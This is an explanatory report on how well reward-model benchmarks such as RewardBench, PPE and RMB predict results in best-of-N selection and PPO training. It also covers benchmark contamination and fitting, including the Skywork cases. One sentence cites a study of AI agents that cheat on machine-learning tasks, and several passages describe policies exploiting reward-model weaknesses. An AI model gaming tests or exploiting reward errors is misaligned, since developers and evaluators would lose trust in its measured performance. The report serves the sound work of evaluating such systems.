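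On JudgeBench, which has far fewer items, the same flip rate would change a judge's accuracy by about 0.8 points, but most of the large gaps between judges should remain after a re-run.

### Ayyagari's reporting rules and their cost

Ayyagari proposes that anyone publishing a leaderboard based on an LLM judge should:

- run the judge at least five times, and report its version, temperature and reasoning budget
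- report how many items ever change verdict, and how often those items flip
- publish the scores from every run
- treat neighbouring models as tied if resampling the prompts cannot separate them
- when claiming that one model beats another, give the probability that it really scores higher
- make sure that the provider is not returning cached verdicts
- use at least two judges from different model families, or state that the result applies to one named judge.

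The same rules apply to benchmarks that score answers individually, with average scores in place of win rates. Evaluators can no longer always fix the temperature, since three of the five judges in Han and Kim's study did not accept a temperature setting.

Ayyagari's experiment cost about $5,000 for roughly half a million verdicts, or about one cent each. At that price, judging one new model five times on Arena-Hard would take 2,500 verdicts and cost about $25. The expense is harder to justify for developers who evaluate many versions of a model every day.

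Re-running a judge is a good way to measure its noise, but it does little to make a leaderboard more precise. For a model that wins half its comparisons on Arena-Hard, averaging five Gemini runs would reduce the standard error from 2.2 points to about 2.1. Judging five times as many prompts once each would take the same number of verdicts and reduce the error to 1.0, but someone would have to write the extra prompts and generate the answers.

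Requiring two judges to agree also does not catch errors they share. In Han and Kim's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each agreed with the voters on 22 of 23 pairs of chatbots, but both got the same pair wrong, so requiring them to agree caught no errors. Pairing either one with GPT-6 Luna removed most of Luna's wrong conclusions, but left a conclusion for only 8 of the 23 pairs. Han and Kim suggest collecting a small set of human labels for the task, which would show directly which judge to trust.

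## Leaderboard rank against results in use

Developers consult leaderboards to find the reward model that will select the best responses or train the best policy. Researchers can test whether a leaderboard predicts these results by using many reward models for the same job, ranking them by the quality of the resulting outputs, and comparing that ranking with the leaderboard's.

Checking leaderboard rank against results in use takes little compute for best-of-N selection. A policy generates its responses once and every reward model picks from the same set, so one study could test 113 reward models. Training takes far more compute because each reward model needs at least one run of its own, and training studies usually cover fewer than 20 reward models. Both kinds of study also need a way to measure quality, such as human votes, tests with known answers, or another reward model that stands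 in for human judgement.

### Human votes on trained chatbots

Frick and colleagues ran an early test of this kind for PPE, using nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them all. The top-scoring response became the "chosen" one and a response of randomly drawn rank became the "rejected" one. The team used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes on the resulting chatbots over six days.

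| Reward model used for training | Accuracy on PPE Correctness | Arena score of the trained chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.69 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 0.62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.60 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.64 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 0.61 | 1189 |
| None (the original Llama) | | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.56 | 1173 |
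| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 0.63 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 0.61 | 1172 |

Each Arena score has a 95% interval of about ten points either way, so four of the nine reward models produced a chatbot that voters did not clearly prefer to the original. One of the four, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scores 92.5 on RewardBench. The best chatbot's 44-point lead over the worst is modest, since it means winning about 56% of votes between the two.

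Among these nine models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena results. PPE predicted the results better, and Frick and colleagues report that accuracy on its human votes was the best predictor, with a Pearson correlation of 0.77. They also found that a model's scores in its weaker categories predicted its Arena score better than its average score did. They suggest that a policy in training can exploit any area where the reward model is weak.

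The figure of 0.77 is probably too high, because the researchers compared more than 70 combinations of metric and category with the same nine results. Among 70 unrelated metrics, one or two would be expected to show a statistically significant positive correlation by chance. Mean accuracy on PPE Correctness, which nobody had to pick from a long list, has a correlation of 0.60 with the scores in the table. There is also a conflict of interest, because Frick and several co-authors were on the team that made the two Athene models, which came first and second. Blind voting protects the Arena scores from this conflict, but it could still have affected the choice of metrics.

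This experiment used only the order of each reward model's scores and not their size, so it resembles best-of-N selection more than PPO.

Zhou and colleagues compared RMB and RewardBench with the results of best-of-N selection on outside alignment benchmarks. RMB correlated more strongly with those results. Its lists, in which one winning response must beat several losing ones, predicted the results better than its pairs did.

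### Accuracy and policy regret

Training on an imperfect reward model produces a worse policy than training on people's true preferences would. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) call this loss policy regret and examine how well the reward model's accuracy predicts it.

Nobody can write down people's true preferences as a formula, so the researchers simulated them. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct after randomly reversing a different share of the preference labels for each. One model then played the part of the true ("golden") reward while the others served as imperfect proxies, and the models took turns in the golden role. Let J be a policy's average golden reward, π₀ the starting policy, and π_proxy and π_gold the policies optimised against the proxy and the golden reward. The researchers estimated regret from

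$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

If the starting policy averages 1.0, optimizing for the golden reward raises the average to 3.0, and optimizing for the proxy raises it to 2.5, then the ratio of the gains is 1.5/2 = 0.75, and the developer has lost a quarter of the possible gain.

Accuracy on RewardBench pairs had a Spearman's rho of 0.75 with this ratio for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, but it was less good at finding the single best reward model. The average 1/rank of the policy from the most accurate proxy would be 1 if that policy always came first and about 0.3 if the choice were random. It was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO, roughly what one would get by always picking the second best.

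These correlations may overstate how well accuracy predicts results in use. The ten reward models share a base model and differ mainly in how many labels the researchers reversed, whereas real reward models also differ in their systematic biases, such as scoring long answers higher.

Random errors alone would make accuracy a good guide. Suppose that a reward model's score equals the true reward plus independent noise, and that both follow normal distributions, as Wen and colleagues assume in their theoretical section. It follows that best-of-N with a reward model of pairwise accuracy a captures a share

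$$\sin\left(\pi\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

of the gain that the true reward would bring. That share is 59% at an accuracy of 70% and 81% at an accuracy of 80%. The experiments did not follow a single curve so neatly. With one golden model, proxies of roughly 70% to 80% accuracy kept improving the true reward as the researchers selected from more responses. With another golden model and proxies in the same range, the true reward eventually fell for nearly every proxy. Researchers call this overoptimization, and two reward models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how soon it starts.

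The choice of test items mattered too. For best-of-N, accuracy on RewardBench's math items correlated with results on math prompts at a rho of 0.61, compared with 0.29 for accuracy on the Chat items. For PPO, the rho between accuracy on the math items and math results was only 0.15. The researchers suggest this is because different kinds of prompt influence one another during training. Comparing five responses per prompt instead of two improved the predictions slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO.

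### Best-of-16 and PPO with the same reward models

For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues tested both uses of reward models. For best-of-N, they had Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, write 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models then chose one response to each prompt, and they scored the chosen responses.

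The average best-of-16 result had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. This is the strongest evidence that a leaderboard can predict results in use, but it doesn't mean the leaderboard can reliably rank reward models with similar scores. If the relationship is linear, models with the same benchmark score still vary about half as much in their best-of-16 results as the whole group does. Factuality had the highest correlation of any domain. Focus and Ties had lower ones, perhaps because none of the seven tests measures those skills directly.

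The researchers used PPO to train Tulu 3 8B SFT in 17 separate runs, each with a different one of their own reward models, and averaged each run's scores on nine tests. The model averaged 54.1 before PPO. A version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. The table shows 12 of the 17 runs.

| Base of the reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
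| Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 8B RL | Tulu and Skywork | 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 58.9 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
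| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, labels reversed | 41.4 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, labels reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest RewardBench 2 score ranked first in best-of-16 selection but 15th in PPO, where it improved the policy by only 0.4 points. Nine reward models that matched the policy's lineage and training prompts all brought it to about 60 after PPO, although their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5.

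The correlation with PPO depends heavily on which reward models one includes.

| Reward models | Spearman's rho, best-of-16 | Spearman's rho, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.79 | −0.04 |
| Without the three trained on reversed labels | 0.67 | −0.72 |
| Nine strong models that match the policy | 0.61 | −0.33 |

The Pearson correlation between benchmark score and PPO performance is 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but −0.72 without the three deliberately bad ones. The positive figure depends on those three models, so it is not good evidence that the leaderboard works for PPO. The negative figure comes mainly from the five models that do not match the policy, which score well on the benchmark but perform badly in training.

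The rho of −0.33 among the nine matching models is too uncertain to show that better scores lead to worse policies, since nine runs are compatible with any true value from about −0.8 to 0.4. The nine PPO results also span only 1.2 points, from 59.5 to 60.7, and repeating a training recipe can evidently change the result by about as much. Two of these reward models have the same base, data, learning rate and number of epochs, but their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3. The two top-scoring Llama-based models also share all their listed settings, and their policies differ by 1.3 points.

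The other benchmarks do no better at predicting PPO results in this group.

| Benchmark | Rho with best-of-16 (nine models) | Rho with PPO (nine models) |
|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| RewardBench | 0.77 | −0.22 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.61 | −0.33 |
| RM-Bench | 0.44 | −0.23 |
| PPE Correctness | 0.34 | −0.44 |

All five benchmarks correlate positively with best-of-16 results, but nine models are too few to rank the benchmarks by the strength of that correlation. The best-of-16 and PPO results have a rho of 0.00 with each other.

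### Shared lineage

The Llama-based reward models did badly in PPO even though they share a base model with the policy. Llama 8B Instruct and Tulu 8B SFT both started from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta and the Allen Institute then trained differently.

Some of the runs can be compared fairly because their reward models differ only in the base model. With both sets of preference data, the PPO score was 60.4 for the Tulu-based reward model and 54.5 and 55.8 for the two Llama-based ones. With the Tulu data alone, it was 59.5 and 60.3 for two Tulu-based models and 56.4 for the Llama-based one. Changing the base from Tulu to Llama lowered the PPO score by three to six points but raised the RewardBench 2 score by four to eleven points.

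The training prompts had a smaller effect. A Tulu-based reward model trained only on Skywork's data, whose prompts differ from those in the PPO runs, led to a score of 58.5, one to two points lower than with the two models trained the same way on Tulu data.

The study does not establish why lineage matters. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts, and each family of reward models ranked responses from related language models higher than the other families did. A Llama-based reward model might therefore pull a Tulu policy towards a style that does not suit it. Or its rewards may have had an unsuitable scale for the PPO settings. The researchers repeated the mismatched runs with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting policy (0.0325 instead of 0.05) and the gap remained, but this tests only a narrow range of settings.

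The evidence also covers only one policy and one base model that doesn't match it. The PPO code made it hard to use a reward model that splits text into tokens differently from the policy, so the researchers left out the Gemma and Qwen models that make up much of the public leaderboard. They advise copying the recipe of a top-scoring reward model and applying it to a base that matches the policy being trained, instead of downloading that model itself.

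### Why the spread of rewards matters

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that training depends on how far apart a reward model's scores are, as well as on their order. For a given prompt, they define reward variance as

$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\left(r(x,y) - \bar{r}(x)\right)^2\right]$$

where the responses y come from the policy π and r̄(x) is their average reward.

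Suppose a policy writes one of four responses, each with 25% probability, and their true order from best to worst is A, B, C, D.

| | A | B | C | D | Pairwise accuracy | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 100% | 0.000125 |
| Reward model 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 67% | 0.157 |

In the simplest form of policy gradient training, each response has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the response more likely. One training step changes the logit in proportion to the response's probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. For response A, that product is 0.25 × 0.015 = 0.004 with the perfectly accurate reward model and 0.25 × 0.675 = 0.169 with the inaccurate one. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the probability of A rises from 25% to 25.1% with the accurate model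 and to 29.4% with the inaccurate one.

Best-of-N selection would reverse this advantage. Both models choose A when it is available, but if the policy writes only B, C and D, the first correctly picks B and the second picks C. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, and that no such guarantee exists for training. They also prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times longer.

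Multiplying the first model's rewards by 30 would fix the problem in this example. To rule out such differences in units, the researchers put all their reward models on a common scale. They then used six of them to train a small language model, Pythia-2.8B. Five had learned from different mixtures of the policy's own responses and other models' responses. The sixth ranked every pair correctly but gave the responses similar scores. The researchers treated the preferences of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true ones.

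| Reward model | Accuracy on other models' responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's responses | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 73.2% | 65.6% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| Perfect accuracy, low variance | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

A public benchmark uses other models' responses, so it would rank the 0% model first among the five ordinary reward models and the 100% model last. The order is reversed on the policy's own responses. After one pass through the training prompts, the improvement in true reward correlated positively with reward variance (rho = 0.71) and negatively with accuracy on other models' responses (rho = −0.54). The policy improved more slowly with the sixth model, an artificial one with perfect accuracy, than with less accurate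 ones. The negative correlation is partly due to this model, and Razin and colleagues point out that accuracy does not generally hurt.

High variance alone was not enough. In a second experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the fastest rise in its own reward, but true quality did not rise as much because the model was inaccurate. An average of accuracy and variance predicted the results of the first experiment better than either alone, with a Pearson correlation of 0.94, though this also comes from only six reward models.

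Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent benefit from measuring accuracy on the policy's own responses. Their reward models differed in the amount of label noise in their training data, not in whose responses they were trained on, so this test may have had little to detect.

### Trials from 2026

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent training comparison. They chose 13 reward models with a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores and used each to train four small policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, with three runs per combination (156 in total). ArmoRM again supplied the true reward.

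Spearman's rho between accuracy and the improvement in true reward stayed below 0.4 for all four policies and was sometimes negative. With 13 reward models, a single rho of 0.4 is compatible with true values from about −0.2 to 0.8. Weak correlations for four policies are stronger evidence than a weak correlation for one, but the four results are not fully independent because all the policies learned from the same reward models. The trends were similar when the researchers measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts, and when a GPT model judged the finished policies.

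Their explanation is that some mistakes by a reward model do little harm and others even help. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. If the policy produces the best response 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time, the average reward is −0.62. The gradient on each response's logit is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which gives 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the best response and 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284 for the mediocre one. The mediocre response therefore becomes dominant, and the policy can keep producing it for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre response −1 would be less accurate but would steer the policy straight towards the best one.

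Shang and colleagues therefore tried a measure that does not count a ranking mistake if every inferior response still scores below the policy's average, since training will not make such responses more likely. This measure usually predicted the results better than plain accuracy, but its correlations were also below 0.4. It has to be recalculated for every policy, so it could not be used to produce a single public ranking.

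For reward models that write out their reasoning before a verdict, *R-Align* (2026) reports Pearson correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 between accuracy on three benchmarks and results after RLHF. On one of the benchmarks, HelpSteer3, all the models scored between 73% and 76%, so accuracy barely distinguished them. A stricter score on the same benchmark, which also accounts for whether the model's reasons were sound, had a correlation of 0.947 with results after RLHF. Because the same paper proposed and tested this score, a test by another group on new reward models would be valuable.

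*PRMB* (2026) covers long counselling conversations and compares benchmark ranks with best-of-N results averaged over four policies. Ranks on its own benchmark correlate with those results at a rho of 0.70, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. The reported p-values imply that only nine reward models were tested, too few to treat the two correlations as different. The study measured success with BERTScore, which automatically compares a reply with a counsellor's reference reply, so a good reply that takes a different approach could score badly.

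*Personalized RewardBench* tested six scalar reward models with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct as the policy. A larger Qwen model judged whether the responses met each user's criteria.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| internlm2-7b-reward | 70.9% (1) | 0.226 (1) | 0.333 (1) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5% (2) | 0.187 (5) | 0.142 (4) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B | 66.9% (3) | 0.190 (3) | 0.165 (3) |
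| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 66.8% (4) | 0.190 (4) | 0.093 (5) |
| internlm2-20b-reward | 65.9% (5) | 0.179 (6) | 0.077 (6) |
| internlm2-1_8b-reward | 54.4% (6) | 0.219 (2) | 0.329 (2) |

The benchmark's rho with these results is 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, while two older personalised test sets reach at most 0.14. With only six reward models, even a rho of 0.8 would not be statistically significant, though the paper describes its own correlations as strong. The paper's confidence intervals describe how precisely the benchmark measures each model's accuracy, not the uncertainty in the correlation from having so few models.

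The smallest InternLM2 model accounts for most of the disagreement between leaderboard rank and results in use. It barely beats chance on the benchmark but comes second in both best-of-16 and PPO. Without it, rho would rise to 0.70 for best-of-16 and 0.90 for PPO.

The PPO results also look unstable. The untrained policy averaged 0.136, and training with two of the six reward models lowered that average. The policy trained with Skywork's 8B model scored 0.361 on lifestyle questions but 0.022 on questions about society. The researchers had switched off the penalty for drifting from the starting policy, which may have let some runs fail.

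### Are results in use a stable standard?

A benchmark can only predict results in use if those results are themselves repeatable. When two measures both contain random error, the correlation that researchers observe is roughly

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, meaning the share of the variation in each that reflects real differences. If half of the variation in training results is noise, even a perfect benchmark would reach a correlation of only 0.71.

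The votes in the PPE study are good evidence because their sampling error accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in Arena scores among the nine chatbots. But each reward model trained only one chatbot, so the study cannot show how much a second training run would have changed the order. In the RewardBench 2 experiment, the pairs with identical recipes suggest that the order of the nine matching models is mostly noise. Malik and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from runs with various settings. This is sensible for a developer who would also pick the best checkpoint, but it hides how easily a reward model leads to a bad run.

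More runs would reduce the noise, but the answer would still depend on the conditions:

- **Policy.** Razin and colleagues found that the best of their four public reward models varied from one policy to another. For best-of-N, Malik and colleagues also tried stronger policies, which answered so many questions correctly that the reward models had little to choose between. Results on the different tests then no longer correlated even with one another. The correlation of 0.87 comes from the weaker policy that they used instead.
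- **Tasks.** In the same study, results on an instruction-following test (IFEval) and a test of factual recall (PopQA) had relatively low correlations with the other tests as well as with the benchmark. Adding more tests of this kind to the average could change which reward model looks best.
- **Length of training.** An inaccurate reward model with high variance can lead at first and fall behind later, when the policy starts to exploit its mistakes. In the Pythia experiment, some reward models beat even the true reward for the first couple of passes through the data.
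- **Measure of quality.** ArmoRM supplies the "true" reward in two of these studies, but it is an ordinary reward model that places 11th of 19 on RMB. A policy that improves by its standards may not improve by human ones. Shang and colleagues addressed this by repeating their analysis with a different reward model in its place.

Some differences between reward models hold up across very different conditions. InternLM2's 7B reward model beat the 20B version when Frick and colleagues trained an 8B Llama policy with DPO and asked Arena visitors to vote. It also won in both uses tested in *Personalized RewardBench*, with a much smaller Qwen policy and an LLM judge. RMB also ranks the 7B model higher, but PPE Correctness ranks it below the 20B.

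## Contamination and fitting to the benchmark

A reward model's benchmark score can rise in three ways without a matching gain in quality. Training data can overlap with the test by accident, a developer can choose data or finished models by their benchmark scores, or a developer can train on the test items. People often call all three contamination, but each leaves different evidence.

When a reward model's training data accidentally overlaps with a benchmark, the same text appears in both, and anyone can search for it if the training data is public. Often only the prompts match. A benchmark item also includes responses and a label, so a model trained on the same prompt with other responses has not been trained on the answer.

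Choosing a reward model by its benchmark score can fit it to the benchmark even when the training data contains none of the benchmark's text, so a search for matching text would find nothing. The main outward sign would be a lead that shrinks on a new test of the same skills.

If a developer trained on test items, the training data would contain matching responses and labels too, unless the developer paraphrased them. The score should also fall if someone changes the items without changing the right answer. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of AI agents that cheat on machine learning tasks, similarly distinguishes between shared sources, near-duplicates that text searches miss, and repeated queries to the same test set.

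Training on test items does not guarantee a perfect score. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six whole benchmarks. The resulting model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for a version trained on 15,000 clean examples and 61.2% for one trained on 1.2 million. A large jump in scores therefore does not prove cheating, because more clean data can produce a larger one.

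### Skywork's 2024 overlap with RewardBench

The best-documented case of overlap involves Skywork's first reward models, which ranked first and seventh on RewardBench in October 2024. Skywork trained them on about 80,000 preference pairs from public datasets and published the collection. In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*, Nathan Lambert, RewardBench's first author, searched that collection for RewardBench prompts, counting two prompts as matching if they shared at least one sequence of seven words.

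The search matched 673 of RewardBench's 2,985 prompts (23%). Of these, 530 are math and code prompts from the Reasoning section, where 37% of prompts matched, compared with 9% in the rest of the benchmark. Each of the six programming languages has between 44 and 53 matches, so the same fifty or so problems probably matched in every language.

Lambert's examples are much longer than a shared seven-word sequence, which could be a stock phrase. The script's match score counts all shared sequences of 7 to 13 words. An unbroken run of L shared words contains L − n + 1 sequences of length n, so it adds 7L − 63 to the score. One example, a request to act as a novelist, scores 350, which corresponds to a run of 59 words. The top match corresponds to a run of 313 words.

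Most of the overlap came from the Magpie Ultra dataset. In the Magpie method, a language model receives an empty chat template and writes a user's request, so the prompts should be new. The model used for Magpie Ultra was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Instruct. Lambert thinks Meta had probably trained it on some of the same prompts, which it then reproduced. RewardBench had also taken some prompts from sources that drew on popular training sets such as Alpaca. Lambert described the contamination as unintentional, published a cleaned dataset and added a flag to the leaderboard for models known to have been trained on the original.

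*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened when Skywork removed the matching Magpie Ultra pairs and retrained both models with the same settings.

| RewardBench section | 8B model, original data | 8B, cleaned data | 27B model, original data | 27B, cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.8 | 94.7 | 95.8 | 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 87.3 | 88.4 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| Safety | 90.6 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 93.0 |
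| Reasoning | 96.2 | 96.7 | 96.1 | 98.1 |
| Overall | 92.5 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 94.3 |

If the overlap had inflated the scores, Reasoning should have fallen most, but it rose for both models. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs had preference labels that conflict with RewardBench's. The small overall gains could also be due to chance, since each figure comes from a single training run. The 8B model's drop in Chat, for example, is a difference of about four prompts.

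Cleaning the data reduced the number of matching training prompts from 5,402 to 445, but those 445 still matched 460 RewardBench prompts. Liu and colleagues then removed the remaining matches and got nearly identical results. A later Skywork experiment also suggests that overlapping prompts alone have little effect on scores. A reward model trained only on Magpie Ultra scored 68.1 on RewardBench, 36th among models trained on 39 public datasets. This comparison assumes that Skywork used the dataset as published.

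The same script also found RewardBench prompts in other developers' data. It matched 800 in Preference 700K, which was used to train several well-known open reward models, and 381 in Nectar. A leaderboard flag for Skywork's dataset alone therefore missed part of the overlap.

### Choosing data by its benchmark score

After releasing the first models, Skywork filtered its data further and added some pairs it had discarded. The RewardBench scores rose to 95.5 for the 8B model and 96.8 for the 27B, three points above the originals. Liu and colleagues did not release these versions. They wrote that it was unclear whether the higher scores reflected overfitting or a better reward signal for RLHF.

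In the paper on Skywork's V2 series, Liu and colleagues used the same method to train a separate reward model on each of 39 datasets. The results show how misleading it can be to choose data by one score. The table shows six of the 39.

| Training data | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | PPE Preference | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity-Preference | 88.1 | 61.0 | 62.8 | 67.3 |
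| Magpie Air | 87.8 | 60.2 | 61.7 | 66.8 |
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3.1) | 87.7 | 59.7 | 61.7 | 67.0 |
| OLMo 2 1B preference mix | 84.2 | 66.7 | 63.1 | 69.4 |
| OLMo 2 13B preference mix | 81.9 | 66.1 | 63.5 | 69.0 |
| Chatbot Arena votes (100,000) | 74.5 | 52.2 | 69.4 | 61.7 |

The first three datasets give the highest RewardBench scores of the 39. A developer who chose by that score would pick Infinity-Preference, and the resulting model would score 5.7 points lower on RewardBench 2 than one trained on the OLMo 2 1B mix. This could happen even if the training data contained no test items.

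Similarly, training on the Chatbot Arena votes gives the highest PPE Preference score of any dataset but a poor average. PPE Preference also consists of Chatbot Arena votes, so the training data could contain some of the same votes or just similar ones. Learning from similar votes is legitimate for a developer who wants to predict Arena votes, but the high score is misleading if the goal is a generally good reward model.

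### Wang's template test

Skywork released the V2 series in July 2025, and its best model outscored every other reward model on all seven benchmarks that Skywork tested. This experimental model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M, was trained on the 26 million pairs used for the rest of the series, plus discarded pairs that Skywork relabelled by swapping the preferred and rejected responses. Skywork did not publish the V2 training data, so nobody outside the company could run Lambert's kind of search on it.

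Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, found the results suspiciously good and tested them indirectly. The 154 knowledge questions in JudgeBench are multiple choice, and each prompt ends by asking for the answer's letter five times, such as KKKKK, only so that a program can extract it more easily. Wang deleted this request from the prompts and the repeated letters from the responses, which still stated the answer elsewhere. A model that judges correctness should score about the same after these deletions.

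The next table gives Wang's percentages as numbers of correct items. The figures for the oldest model are approximate because its percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of items.

| Skywork reward model | Correct before | Correct after | Items lost | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 124 | 103 | 21 | 13.6 |
| V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 115 | 108 | 7 | 4.6 |
| V2-Qwen3-8B | 107 | 98 | 9 | 5.9 |
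| Llama-3.1-8B v0.2 | 92 | 83 | 9 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B v0.1 | about 90 | about 82 | 8 or 9 | 5.5 |

The 40M model went from nine items ahead of its closest sibling to five items behind. This reversal is weak evidence, because a five-item gap out of 154 could easily be chance. The stronger evidence is that the 40M model lost 21 items while the others lost 7 to 9.

The statistical significance of that difference depends on how many items changed in each direction, which Wang does not report. The 14-item difference between the top two models' losses is nearly three standard errors if every change was from right to wrong, and just under two if a quarter were from wrong to right. The usual significance thresholds are also too lenient here, because Wang chose this model because its scores looked too good and ran one of many possible tests.

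All five models got fewer items right after the edit, so it probably made the task harder for all of them. The repeated letters may draw attention to the final answer, and some responses may read oddly without them. The 40M model might rely on that cue more than the others. Such reliance need not come from test items. Wu and colleagues found that one of Skywork's older models lost 22 points when they swapped the answer formats in RewardBench's math pairs. Wang calls the design imperfect and concludes only that the 40M model "possibly (but not definitively)" gamed the benchmark.

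A stronger test would use new multiple-choice questions with the same five-letter request. If deleting the request lowered the 40M model's score on them as much as it did on JudgeBench, the cause would be the format. If the score fell much less, the model would seem to have learned something about JudgeBench's items.

Wang also suspected an interaction between the training data and the base model, because the Llama-based model scored much higher than the Qwen-based one. Two of the gaps Wang cites, 13.4 points on RM-Bench and 10 on JudgeBench, match the 40M model, which had extra training data. When both models are trained on the same data, the gaps are 10.2 and 6.6 points. High scores from this data are not unique to Llama. The V2 paper reports that a model based on Google's Gemma-2-9B averages 82.8 on the seven benchmarks, between Qwen3-8B at 79.3 and Llama-3.1-8B at 85.8.

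### Skywork's evidence

The March 2026 version of the V2 paper presents Skywork's evidence against contamination but does not discuss Wang's test. Liu and colleagues removed every training example that shared a 13-word sequence with the first prompt of any benchmark item. About 23% of these matches turned out to be false alarms. They later ran a stricter search for shared sequences of 5 to 13 words in both prompts and responses, and an LLM judge found no true contamination among the matches.

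The instruction to repeat the letter is 15 words long, so the original filter should have matched any training prompt that contained it word for word to JudgeBench and deleted that prompt. If the filter worked as described, the 40M model in Wang's result did not learn the template from exact copies of the instruction. Wang raises the possibility that it learned from paraphrases, which n-gram searches miss. The stricter search relies on one language model to decide what counts as contamination, and Skywork does not report how many matches that model rejected.

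Filtering the preference data cannot remove what a base model learned during pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) presents evidence that Qwen2.5's pretraining data included widely used mathematics tests, including MATH-500. Several reward model benchmarks take questions from tests of this kind. A reward model built on a base model that memorized the answers could judge responses to those questions correctly and do worse on new ones.

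Wang had also complained that Skywork did not show whether its models were useful for training. The later version of the paper adds a test of this. Skywork used reinforcement learning to train two policies with each of four reward models, and averaged their results on the chatbot tests MT-Bench, WildBench and two versions of Arena-Hard.

| Reward model used for training | Average on the seven reward benchmarks | Llama-3.1-8B policy | Qwen2.5-7B policy |
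|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Older Skywork 8B, v0.2 | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Older Skywork 27B, v0.2 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| V2-Qwen3-4B | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The four reward models rank in the same order with both policies as they do on the benchmarks. If the V2 models scored higher only because of test material in their training data, the policies trained with them should not have been better. The results include no repeated runs, and Skywork chose the training prompts from its own preference data.

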